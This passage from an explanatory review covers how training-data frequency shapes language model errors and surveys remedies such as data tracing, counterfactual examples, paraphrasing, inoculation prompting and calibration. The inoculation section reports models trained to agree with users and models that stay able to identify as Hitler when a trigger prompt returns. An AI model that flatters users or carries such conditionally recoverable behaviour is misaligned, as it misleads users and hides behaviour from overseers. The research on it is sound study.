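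These 250 questions belong to a collection of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to disagree with users when appropriate. Removing the whole collection made the model reject true facts less often overall, so the error depended on related examples as well as on those with the same wording.

To find suspicious patterns in the first place, Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF. Unlike OLMoTrace, it doesn't need an exact match:

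1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training question and ten of every answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples".
2. The software sorts the question descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings.
3. Given a bad answer, a language model picks out the features most responsible for the problem.
4. The software finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data and counts which features their questions share.
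5. The feature of the user's prompt with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in elaborate language. TURF linked 831 of the 1,000 closest matches to questions with formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding collection. This evidence is only correlational, and a feature that is common throughout the data could also score highly, so confirming the cause requires retraining.

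Murray and colleagues retrained only on example answers, without repeating the later stages of post-training. They also measured three other habits in the released versions of Tülu 3 and found that later training strengthened some and weakened others but removed none. Two of these habits and one other appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

This kind of tracing isn't possible for a closed model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" but in none of the 20 trials of "2+5=7?". The wording clearly affects the answer, but Murray and colleagues couldn't search the model's post-training data to find out why.

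Retraining is also much harder when the suspected text comes from pretraining, because that is the longest and most expensive stage. Researchers can use small models or artificial text, or change only part of the data, as in an experiment in the next section that replaced 1% of a corpus.

### Is frequency itself the cause?

Common and rare text differ in ways that can be mistaken for an effect of frequency. Rare items may be harder, as with reverse alphabetical order in the second section. Manna and colleagues' model tended to score higher on the grammatical constructions where people and other models also scored higher. The correlations were moderate (0.38 to 0.52), but difficulty may explain some of the model's failures.

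Test sentences can also differ by accident in how common their wording is. One BLiMP construction tests whether a verb needs an object, with pairs such as "Robert has saluted" and "Robert has gone to". Only the first is a complete sentence, but "go" is far more common than "salute", and "gone to" is a familiar word pair. On the words that differ, a word-pair model would have a perplexity of 5,112 for the correct version and 84 for the incorrect one. Many other pairs in this construction also match an uncommon verb with a common phrase, although the grammar doesn't require this. Manna and colleagues therefore don't treat the construction as a fair test of what the model learned.

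Sentence length causes a related problem because perplexity is based on the average loss per token. Suppose a sentence has three tokens with losses of 2, 3 and 10 bits. The average is 5 bits, so the perplexity is 32. Adding a predictable word with a loss of 1 bit lowers the average to 4 and the perplexity to 16, even though the longer sentence is only half as probable as the shorter one. A sentence can therefore do better on a perplexity-based test just because it contains an extra preposition.

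Running the same test on a model that didn't learn from the suspected data can help rule out question difficulty as the cause of an error. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's training examples for finding information in a text, which call for short answers such as "YES" or "No". The logic stayed the same, but Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, barely changed. If the new style had simply made the questions harder, Qwen2 should have done worse too.

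## Can changes to the training data reduce the errors?

Murray and colleagues removed a stock phrase from a model's answers by deleting it from the training examples. Developers can't delete every common word, but they can stop a word from predicting one answer by adding examples in which it appears with a different answer.

Suppose "nobody" appears in the hypothesis of 100 training examples for the inference task. In 90 of them the hypothesis contradicts the premise, and in the other 10 it follows from the premise. A model that uses only this word can answer "contradiction" and be right 90% of the time. A developer then adds 80 counterexamples in which a hypothesis with "nobody" follows from its premise. With 90 examples of each kind, the word alone gives the right answer only half the time. The lowest average loss a model can reach from the word alone rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so using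 the premise can now reduce the loss by more.

Adding training examples reduces the errors only if the new examples don't share a feature that predicts their answer. In the 2019 experiments on BERT, the added passive sentences all had the same answer, and the model learned to give that answer to every passive sentence.

### Counterexamples for suspect word pairs

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, December 2025) automated this remedy for SNLI, a set of about 550,000 inference pairs based on photo captions. When SNLI's creators asked people to write a false statement about a caption, many negated the caption. As a result, "Nobody is" appears in 1,784 examples labeled as contradictions and in none with another label. A model that saw only the written statements, without the captions, scored 61.6%, compared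 with 33.3% for guessing.

To find such pairs of words, Román Jaimes scored each word pair w with each label l:

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)]

The first factor is higher for word pairs that are common with that label, and the second is higher for pairs that predict it. An older version of the score used the raw count instead of its logarithm, which ranked "in the" highest for contradictions even though only 42% of its uses were in contradictions. With the logarithm, "nobody is" scores 8.26 and "in the" about 2.4.

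GPT-5-mini then edited the premises, changing as few words as possible, so that the same hypothesis had a different correct label. For example, "The boys are outside" followed from one original caption, but the edited caption put the boys' trampoline indoors. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the results, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both models accepted.

The model under test was ELECTRA-Small, a small model already trained on SNLI. It received further training either on the counterexamples and their originals alone, or on an equal mix of these and random SNLI pairs, redrawn on each pass through the data. In the last column, a pair counts only if the model labels both the original and the edited version correctly:

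| Further training | Original SNLI test | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Counterexamples and their originals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in old examples kept the whole gain and avoided most of the loss. Román Jaimes attributes the larger loss without them to forgetting. The change in label proportions may also have contributed, because "neutral" made up a third of SNLI but only about a sixth of the new set. A small loss on the original test isn't necessarily bad, since some of the original score came from the shortcut.

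The gain is harder to interpret because GPT-5-mini wrote the counterexamples for both training and the test by the same method, and the test targeted many of the same word pairs. If GPT-5-mini's edits have a distinctive style, ELECTRA could have learned to recognise edited captions and reverse the usual answer, which would raise its score on this test. A test written independently by people would show whether that explains the gain.

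The method also depends on labels. Each SNLI sentence pair has one of three labels, so a program can count how often each word appears with each label. Ordinary web text has no such labels, and counting word pairs wouldn't reveal a link between an answer and a sentence structure.

### Replacing 1% of a pretraining corpus

In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (April 2026), Renduchintala and Bhatia changed the pretraining text instead, to test whether models fail on some grammar because ordinary text contains too few examples of it. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter design from 2019, on 100 million tokens of web text and chose the nine BLiMP constructions on which it did worst. It scored below 50%, the level of guessing, on all nine.

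For each construction, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the web text with documents by GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model. These million tokens contained about 3,000 sentences with the construction, spread through text in many genres. A control model had 1% of model-written text that didn't target any construction. The last column gives the highest score from the eight runs that targeted a different construction:

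| Example of the construction | Web text only | Control | Targeted | Best when targeting another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests who Ana knew ever laughed | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% | 45.4% |
| Each guest was there waiting | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% | 21.8% |
| Ana knows what the man that lives here bought | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% | 33.3% |
| Has Ana ever left? | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% | 38.3% |
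| It's herself that Ana blamed | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% | 50.8% |
| Who did Ana's teaching maths annoy? | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| Ben would buy what car? | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% | 55.9% |
| Which car did Ana sell and Ben buy? | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% | 56.2% |
| The girls who met Ana blamed themselves | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% | 51.9% |

Scores improved for eight of the nine targeted constructions, and each of the eight scored higher in its own run than in any of the other ten. That is good evidence that the added sentences helped. But only four ended well above guessing, and two stayed below it. Some of the gains also have little to do with the targeted construction. For example, the score for "only" more than doubled when the added text targeted "Each guest was there waiting". Renduchintala and Bhatia report one score per mix, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they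 repeated the training.

More web text is a poor substitute. The same design trained on 100 times as much web text reached 57.8% on "only" but stayed at 36.2% on "It's herself that Ana blamed". Llama 3 70B, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on that construction, far below the small model's 78.9%. A larger sample of the same kind of text keeps roughly the same proportions, so it may not correct an error that depends on them.

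Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scarce data was the main bottleneck for the eight constructions that improved. However, they didn't count how often the constructions occur in web text, and the models may have learned word sequences instead of the rule. For example, "It's herself that Ana blamed" is right and "It's herself that blamed Ana" is wrong. A model could learn from thousands of sentences that a name follows "it's herself that" without learning what "herself" can refer to. In all eight constructions, the right and wrong sentences differ in word order or in a small grammatical word. In the one that didn't improve, they differ only in "themselves" or "herself", so the model must link the pronoun to the right noun. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that this noun is too far from the pronoun and another is too close. The results fit both their explanation and the possibility that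 the models learned only word sequences. The test can't distinguish between the two because its sentences follow the same templates as the added text.

The amount of training data that had to be replaced varied widely. For "It's herself that Ana blamed", replacing 0.01% of the data, or about 30 sentences each used 20 times in training, raised the score to 72.3%. For "only", the score was 41.9% with 0.01% replaced, 31.0% with 0.1% and 69.4% with 1%.

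Average scores across BLiMP mostly held steady or rose slightly, but accuracy fell on some individual constructions, which a developer who checked only the average would miss. When the added text targeted "Ben would buy what car?", accuracy on phrases like "the forgotten article" fell from 91.4% to 74.1%.

### Does varied sentence structure help?

Shaib and colleagues did not test the remedy they recommended, which was more varied sentence structures within each domain.

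The counting argument suggests that variety within a domain may not be enough. If each of 17 domains had ten templates but shared none with the others, every template would still identify its domain with certainty. A template stops being a clue only when it also appears in other domains. More templates could still help indirectly, because each would be rarer and less useful to learn.

The closest controlled test since then supports varying the training text, but in a very artificial setting. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny models on 100 invented facts, each a pair of tokens placed inside sequences from ten templates. They varied the number of templates each fact appeared in from one to nine, while keeping its total number of appearances about the same. They then tested each fact in templates it had not appeared in during training.

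In one experiment, models learned facts placed in templates, which were random sequences built from three filler tokens. When the templates put facts in different positions, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates recalled it almost perfectly in those templates but often failed in new ones, even after longer training. Models that had seen more templates eventually succeeded but learned more slowly, so a medium amount of variety worked best when training was short. When every template put the fact in the same place, low variety caused only a slight delay. These results show that variety can matter, but because the templates were artificial, they don't show how much variety English text needs.

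In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested the effect of varying the wording of real instructions on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Training on about five wordings of each task, instead of one, raised scores for overlap with reference answers by 1.4 to 4.1 points. In a closer test of the two smallest models, the first few extra wordings helped most.

Large differences between wordings remained across the training methods. The gap between the best and worst wordings was 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. There was usually no single bad wording to remove, because the best wording depended on the question. Sadrieh found that different wordings of the same example often pushed the model's internal numbers in opposite directions during training. Resolving these conflicts roughly halved the variation between wordings in the two smallest models,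 but it did not always make the answers correct. In one example that Sadrieh inspected, the model gave the same wrong answer to every wording.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a better-controlled test, on a model that controls robots. Rewording the instructions lowered the model's success rate by 36.8 percentage points, but by only 4.0 points after training on paraphrased instructions. A copy given the same amount of extra training on the original wording still lost 43.6 points, so extra training alone can't explain the improvement. Some of the test paraphrases may have been in the training data, which would make the method look more effective than it is.

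These experiments show that varied wording can make models less sensitive to rephrasing. They don't test whether it stops a model from answering "France" to a question about food just because the question is structured like one about countries. Testing that would require repeating the experiment by Shaib and colleagues with several templates per domain, including some shared across domains.

Developers can at least check that no template dominates a dataset. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a collection of about 1.08 billion model-written instructions, no template accounts for more than 0.09% of them. But 0.09% is almost a million instructions, and if they all concerned one subject, the template would still help predict that subject.

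### Removing copies and adding paraphrases

Deduplication, or removing repeated text, takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which phrase causes trouble. According to the review of earlier research in *Merlin* (2026), removing exact copies reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. This could weaken a model's recall of a famous riddle, but it would miss the many copies that differ slightly. The same review reports that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

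Suppose a corpus contains 20 exact copies of a riddle and 80 reworded ones, and each reworded copy has 0.8 times the effect of an exact one. If the effects add up, the copies together count as 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 84 exact copies. Removing 19 of the exact copies reduces the total to 65, a drop of less than a quarter. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even heavily deduplicated collections contain near-copies and paraphrased templates.

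A stricter filter could remove those too, but repetition can be useful. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that repeating some stories during training helped a model predict new ones, although the model also memorised the repeated stories. Other research, summarised in *FictionalQA* (2025), links more mentions of a person or thing in the training text to better factual knowledge of it. Deduplication also doesn't add the altered riddles that the training text lacks. These results concern memorisation and general performance, so they don't show whether a model trained on deduplicated text would answer correctly when the riddle is changed so that the cowboy leaves on Monday.

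Adding paraphrases to the training data could help when a model knows a fact but recalls it only with certain wording, as in the experiments by Ruscio and Thompson. In an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, paraphrased biographies raised a model's recall of facts about invented people from 9.7% to 96.6%.

The effect is much smaller for complex material. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 models on 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating the originals, adding nine paraphrases of each, and adding explanations in the form of blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers. Each version used the same number of tokens about the documents. In the setup closest to OLMo-2's real pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model had these scores on multiple-choice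 questions:

| Added text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions drawn from them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Adding paraphrases to the training data worked about as well as repeating the original text, and adding explanations helped more. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helped only when the model was trained on few examples per update, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Their questions test what a model has learned, so the gains are evidence that these changes help with missing knowledge, but not that they make a model less biased toward a common wrong answer.

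### Stating the unwanted rule during training

Sometimes a developer knows about a misleading pattern but can't easily remove it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) suggest leaving the answers as they are and adding to each training prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer omits the instruction when people use the model.

They tested this on restaurant reviews, which Llama 3 8B had to score from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on the training pattern would do badly. One of their instructions was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

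Training with the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Wichers and colleagues averaged at least ten training runs for each version. Instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

They explain the effect with a simple model. Training changes behaviour only as far as the examples differ from what the model already does. If the instruction already makes the model rate ambiance reviews highly, there is little left to learn:

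change without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose reliance on ambiance is measured from 0 to 100, and the training data rewards a level of 80. Before training, the model scores 10 without the instruction and 70 with it. If k is 0.9, training adds 0.9 × (80 − 70) = 9 points, so the model scores 19 without the instruction, compared with 80 after ordinary training.

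Developers can also choose an instruction before training by measuring how strongly each candidate produces the pattern in the untrained model. In the restaurant test, instructions that produced it more strongly tended to work better (a correlation of 0.90), but the relation was weaker in other tasks. In a mathematics task where the model learned to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

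Inoculation prompting requires the developer to know the pattern well enough to describe it, and the model still learns the pattern. When Wichers and colleagues told the trained model to favour ambiance, it relied on the pattern more than a model trained without the instruction. Later studies found the same problem with other behaviours. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models never identified themselves as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Slight paraphrases of that prompt also brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that the method makes a behaviour less common by default but leaves it accessible.

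This may be acceptable for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, since few users would ask for it. The concern is greater if ordinary prompts can trigger the behaviour by accident. A refined version of the method in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) produced lower average levels of the unwanted trait in all 36 comparisons with prompts that didn't ask for it, and the difference was clear in 33.

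### When a model writes the training text

Most of these remedies use one model to write training text for another, because having people write it would be slow and expensive. The cost is falling. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that for most kinds of rewriting, models with about a billion parameters did nearly as well as larger ones. The paper's collection of rewritten text has 486 billion tokens, more than three times the 150 billion needed to replace 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, so a replacement on that scale is possible. But replacing a separate 1% for each known weakness would soon use up a large share of the corpus, and checking whether the changes worked would require training a large model again.

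Model-written text also has patterns of its own, such as the repeated templates and stock phrases that researchers find in finished assistants. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that standard methods of generating training text bring diminishing returns because the text lacks stylistic variety. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found that original web text was still essential for variety in language. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) found that the structure of the language becomes less rich when developers train models repeatedly on model output.

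Even a small share of added text may have an effect. In the GPT-2 experiment, the control text targeted no construction and made up only 1% of the corpus, yet scores fell on six of the nine constructions. The largest drop was from 23.4% to 12.6%, on "Each guest was there waiting". Some of these drops could be chance, since each mix had only one score. Renduchintala and Bhatia had already varied the genre and vocabulary of the added documents to avoid repetition.

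## What can be done with a model that is already trained?

Most people who use a language model can't change its training data, but they can change the prompt. People who run a model on their own computers can also change how the software turns the model's probabilities into text.

### Rewording the prompt

If models handle common text better than rare text, it should help to rewrite a question in more common words. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, recommend this as a general rule: when several phrasings mean the same thing, use the most frequent one. They score a sentence by the geometric mean of its word frequencies:

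frequency of sentence = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

Here K is the number of words and f₁ to f_K are their frequencies in public collections of text. Suppose the words of a four-word sentence occur 1,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 times per million. Their product is 10⁹, and the score is its fourth root, about 178. Replacing the rarest word with one that occurs 1,000 times per million raises the score to about 562. The score ignores word order, so a shuffled sentence scores the same as the original.

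For their main test, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in ten rarer and ten more common ways. They kept the versions with the lowest and highest scores. Three people trained in English linguistics then compared both versions with the original problem. The researchers kept the 738 problems for which all three reviewers were confident that the meaning stayed the same.

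| Model | Rare wording | Common wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.0% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3% | 32.5% |

The gain is about eight points for every model here except the smallest. On commonsense questions, it was only about two points.

These results don't isolate the effect of frequency, because the instructions to GPT-4o-mini asked for "less common, more complex words" in one set and "more common, simpler words" in the other. By a standard readability formula, the common versions were about two school grades easier. Lu and colleagues point out that complexity and frequency are only weakly correlated in these problems. But the experiment compares the two sets, which still differ in average reading difficulty.

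The comparison for translation from English is better controlled. Among 144 pairs with almost equally complex grammar, translations of the common version still scored 4.8 points higher on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. However, the reference translates the original sentence, so a faithful translation of an oddly worded version loses points. In one rare version, "child abuse" had become "child exploitation", which also shows that the human check let some changes of meaning through.

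Another limitation of the arithmetic test is that it compares two rewrites only with each other, not with the question a person would have typed. In a separate study, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 84.5% on GSM8K questions in their original wording, well above the 67.1% in the table. The prompts and the selection of problems differed, so this comparison is rough, but both rewrites may have lowered accuracy, with the rare one lowering it more.

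Lu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's average loss is lower on the more frequent of two paraphrases if the difference in frequency is large enough. They acknowledge that a lower loss on the question doesn't guarantee a better answer. In White and Arase's grammar tests, for example, rare words made sentences far less probable but barely changed accuracy.

In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) changed the sentence structure of problems instead of their vocabulary. They tested five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of arithmetic problems. For each problem a model got wrong, they looked for the one with the most similar grammatical structure among those it had got right. Llama 3 then rewrote the failed problem to match that structure, and the original model tried again. On GSM8K, the smallest gain in accuracy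 was 4.3 points for Qwen (from 84.5% to 88.9%), and the largest was 11.7 points for Granite (from 24.0% to 35.7%).

Williamson and colleagues re-asked only the failed problems, so these gains could not have been negative. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 problems right, and rewording reverses the outcome for one in ten. Then 25 wrong answers would become right and 75 right answers would become wrong, so accuracy would fall from 75% to 70%. Re-asking only the failed problems would instead show it rising to 77.5%. A fair test would rewrite every problem and compare the results with those from ordinary paraphrases that don't copy a solved problem.

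The rewrites may also have made the problems easier. One problem began with Luke spending time at the beach, while its rewrite began with a sandcastle with four levels. One person checked ten rewrites and found that all kept the original meaning, but the models had solved all ten, so the check is weak evidence about the others.

Williamson and colleagues also report that failed GSM8K problems scored higher for grammatical complexity, on a measure they describe as independent of length. But the score includes the total number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, which probably makes up most of it. A longer problem therefore scores higher, and may also need more steps of arithmetic.

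Using this method in practice would require knowing which answers are wrong. The researchers outline a version that would rewrite the most complex quarter of problems without checking the answers first, but they didn't run it.

More familiar wording can also make errors more likely. When Malek and colleagues rewrote altered puzzles to remove their resemblance to the famous ones, every model did better. A program that rewrites questions in the most familiar form could instead bring an altered riddle closer to the original. Common words may help when a question contains obscure vocabulary, but they are unlikely to help when it is too much like a famous one.

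### Correcting the scores of fixed answers

When a model chooses from a short list of answers, software can correct its preference for common ones. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method for doing this with GPT-3. In one test, GPT-3 had to sort texts into 14 equally common topics, but it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a topic more often when its name was more common in Google's digitised books (a correlation of 0.67).

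Their method, contextual calibration, measures this preference with an input that contains no information, such as "N/A" in place of a film review. One prompt gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The software then divides the probability of each answer by its probability for the empty input:

corrected pᵢ = (pᵢ / eᵢ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ / eⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i for the real input and eᵢ is its probability for the empty one. The sum in the denominator makes the corrected probabilities add up to 1. For example:

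| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Real review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Real review divided by empty input | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Corrected probability | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction reverses the answer. The model still gave "positive" the higher probability, but that probability was lower than with no review at all, so the text of the review was evidence for "negative". In terms of Bayes' rule, the method removes the learned prior and keeps the evidence.

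Contextual calibration assumes that all the answers are equally likely before the model reads the input, so it removes the model's prior. This is a mistake when the prior is accurate. If 70% of the reviews are positive, the model was right to start from a probability of 0.7 for "positive", and its original answer was better than the calibrated one.

Dividing by the model's result for an empty input also fails when that input isn't neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards "yes", and dividing by that result introduces a new bias. The choice of empty input also affects accuracy on ordinary tasks. In one test on news topics, accuracy was 48.5% without the correction, 57.3% when the empty input was "abc" and 64.5% when it was "N/A".

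The correction could improve accuracy greatly. Without examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model classified 43.9% of news articles correctly before the correction and 73.9% after it. Accuracy on factual questions improved much less, from 23.5% to 30.1% without examples, and with four examples it went from 62.0% to 61.8%. This fits the later finding by Ruscio and Thompson that removing a general preference for common tokens from inside a model recovers few facts.

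A related problem arises when each question has different options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower one. Most of the probability for the right country goes to "USA" and "United States", which leaves little for the unusual name.

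Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase, such as "the answer is:":

score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | generic phrase)

Suppose "Canada" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.002 after the generic phrase, so its score is 10. If "U.S. of A." has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001, its score is 100. "U.S. of A." is chosen because it is 100 times as likely after the question as after the generic phrase, even though it is less likely than "Canada" in both cases.

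These are results for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Test | Most probable option | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science questions) | 73.5% | 63.3% |

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the two losses to how the tests were made. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases from science lessons, so common wording is a useful clue. In HellaSwag, many wrong endings are strange in themselves, and the correction discards that information.

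They also tested whether competition between phrasings was the cause. Normally, the model chooses between "The bar closed because it was crowded" and "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" by comparing the probabilities of their endings. They reversed the sentences and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after each reason. Both options then end in the same words, so neither has an advantage from being a common phrase. If competition had been holding scores down, accuracy should have risen. It rose in four of the eight models but fell in three, including the two largest. The correction often worked, but the reason is still unclear from this test.

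Both methods suit a model that picks one short answer from a list, but not an assistant that reasons at length and then answers in its own words, because many different sentences can express the same answer.

### Comparing predictions with and without a text

More recent research applies the same kind of correction to every token of a longer answer, usually to fix cases where a model has a document in its prompt but answers from memory. In an example from *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2023), the prompt lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answers that Argentina has won twice.

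Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each token, once with the supplied text and once without it. It then favours tokens that the text made more likely:

new score = P(token | with text) × [P(token | with text) / P(token | without text)]^α

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and at 0 the model writes as usual. One of their tests asks a model to finish a proverb with an unusual word, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". The instruction counts as the supplied text. With invented probabilities and α set to 1, the calculation looks like this:

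| | "never" | "early" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| With the instruction | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| New score | 0.54 | 2 |

The instruction made "early" ten times as likely, so it now ranks above "never". This method removes what the model expects after these particular words, whereas contextual calibration removes a general preference for common words. It is therefore better suited to famous sayings and familiar facts.

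Shi and colleagues tested proverbs, questions about documents in which another name had replaced the right answer, and questions about unaltered documents:

| | LLaMA-30B, usual method | LLaMA-30B, corrected | FLAN-T5 11B, usual method | FLAN-T5 11B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a new ending | 25.8% | 50.6% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Altered documents | 9.6% | 37.7% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
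| Unaltered documents | 23.8% | 34.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |

LLaMA-30B improved greatly but still got about half the proverbs wrong. FLAN-T5, which had been post-trained, had less to gain and lost three points on the unaltered documents. Shi and colleagues attribute that loss to FLAN-T5 having already been trained on those questions.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, show how context-aware decoding can replace a right answer with a wrong one. They asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a text that named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with and without the text, but the method changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

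This can happen because the formula penalises a word to which the model already gave a high probability without the text. Suppose "Gambon" has a probability of 0.9 without the text and 0.8 with it, while "Harris" goes from 0.01 to 0.1. With α set to 1, "Gambon" scores 0.71 and "Harris" scores 1. Two variants from 2025, AdaCAD and CoCoA, adjust the strength of the correction at each token, but they produced the same error in this example.

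Tao and Agrawal instead choose between the two predictions at each token:

1. If the predictions are similar and the model is confident without the text, use the prediction without the text.
2. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the text, use the prediction with it.
3. If neither applies, use a correction like the one above.

They report that the third step is rarely necessary, so most of the benefit comes from deciding when to trust the text. However, their controlled tests favour a rule for making that decision, because at least one of the model's two predictions, with and without the text, is always correct. Two of the three test sets contain only questions that the model answered correctly without the text, and the third contains only questions that it got wrong without the text and right with it.

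Methods of this kind need the model's probabilities at every token. Tao and Agrawal could not run theirs on GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI doesn't provide the token scores it requires. Research on the approach continues, for example in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (November 2026).

An altered riddle would be harder to correct this way than a proverb, because the proverb test has a separate instruction that the software can leave out. In the cowboy riddle, the change from "Sunday" to "Monday" is part of the question, so the software would need to know which word to remove or what the original riddle said. Identifying the altered word reliably would solve most of the problem.

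### Filtering recurring mistakes

Another approach is to learn which mistakes a model keeps making and stop them as it writes. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, built a system for this called PALLA. It needs an automatic checker, such as a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run and reports errors. PALLA works in four steps:

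1. The model produces between 50 and 500 sample outputs, and the checker separates the valid ones from the invalid ones.
2. The software groups the invalid outputs by the type of error.
3. A stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, writes short programs called filters that recognise each group. The software keeps a filter only if it catches bad samples and leaves almost all the good ones alone.
4. When the model writes something new, the filters check the text so far. If one of them finds a mistake, the software bans that beginning and the model starts again.

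A few filters can catch many mistakes. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in MLIR, a specialised programming language, it often used commands that don't exist. One filter that banned three of these commands caught 35.0% of the model's invalid outputs. The three most active filters together caught 51.7%, and all 20 caught 74.2%.

The largest improvement was in the programs that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, wrote in TypeScript, a common programming language. The share that compiled rose from 16.0% to 70.0%. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, but the number of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts also rose, from 16 to 29 out of 50.

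Starting again uses more tokens, on average 26.5% more for summaries of conversations, 31.3% more for descriptions of molecules and 60.5% more for MLIR. Qwen2.5-1.5B used 914% more in TypeScript, or about ten times as many. Llama3.1-8B needed about five times as many because it tended to make mistakes near the end, such as adding an explanation after the code, so each restart discarded almost a whole answer.

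Filters made for one model may not work for another. In MLIR, they caught 69.4% of the errors of the model they came from but only 24.4% of other models' errors. In the summaries, where the usual mistake was to reveal a person's name, the figures were 83.4% and 68.1%. One TypeScript filter rejected any answer that began with blank space. When Qwen2.5-1.5B began an answer that way, the answer was almost always empty. Gemma 3 12B often began valid answers with blank space, so the filter would have rejected most of its valid answers.

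PALLA also has little to learn from when a model is already reliable. Gemma's TypeScript compiled 95.0% of the time, which left only 25 bad samples, and the resulting filters caught just 4.0% of the errors.

Some of these errors look like frequency bias. For example, Kim and colleagues mention models that use the names of Python functions when writing TypeScript. But they didn't compare the mistakes with training text. PALLA treats every recurring mistake the same way, whatever its cause, which is an advantage for a developer who only wants the mistakes to stop. The method can't easily correct a familiar but false claim, because there is no equivalent of a compiler for checking facts.

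### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how much control they require over the model:

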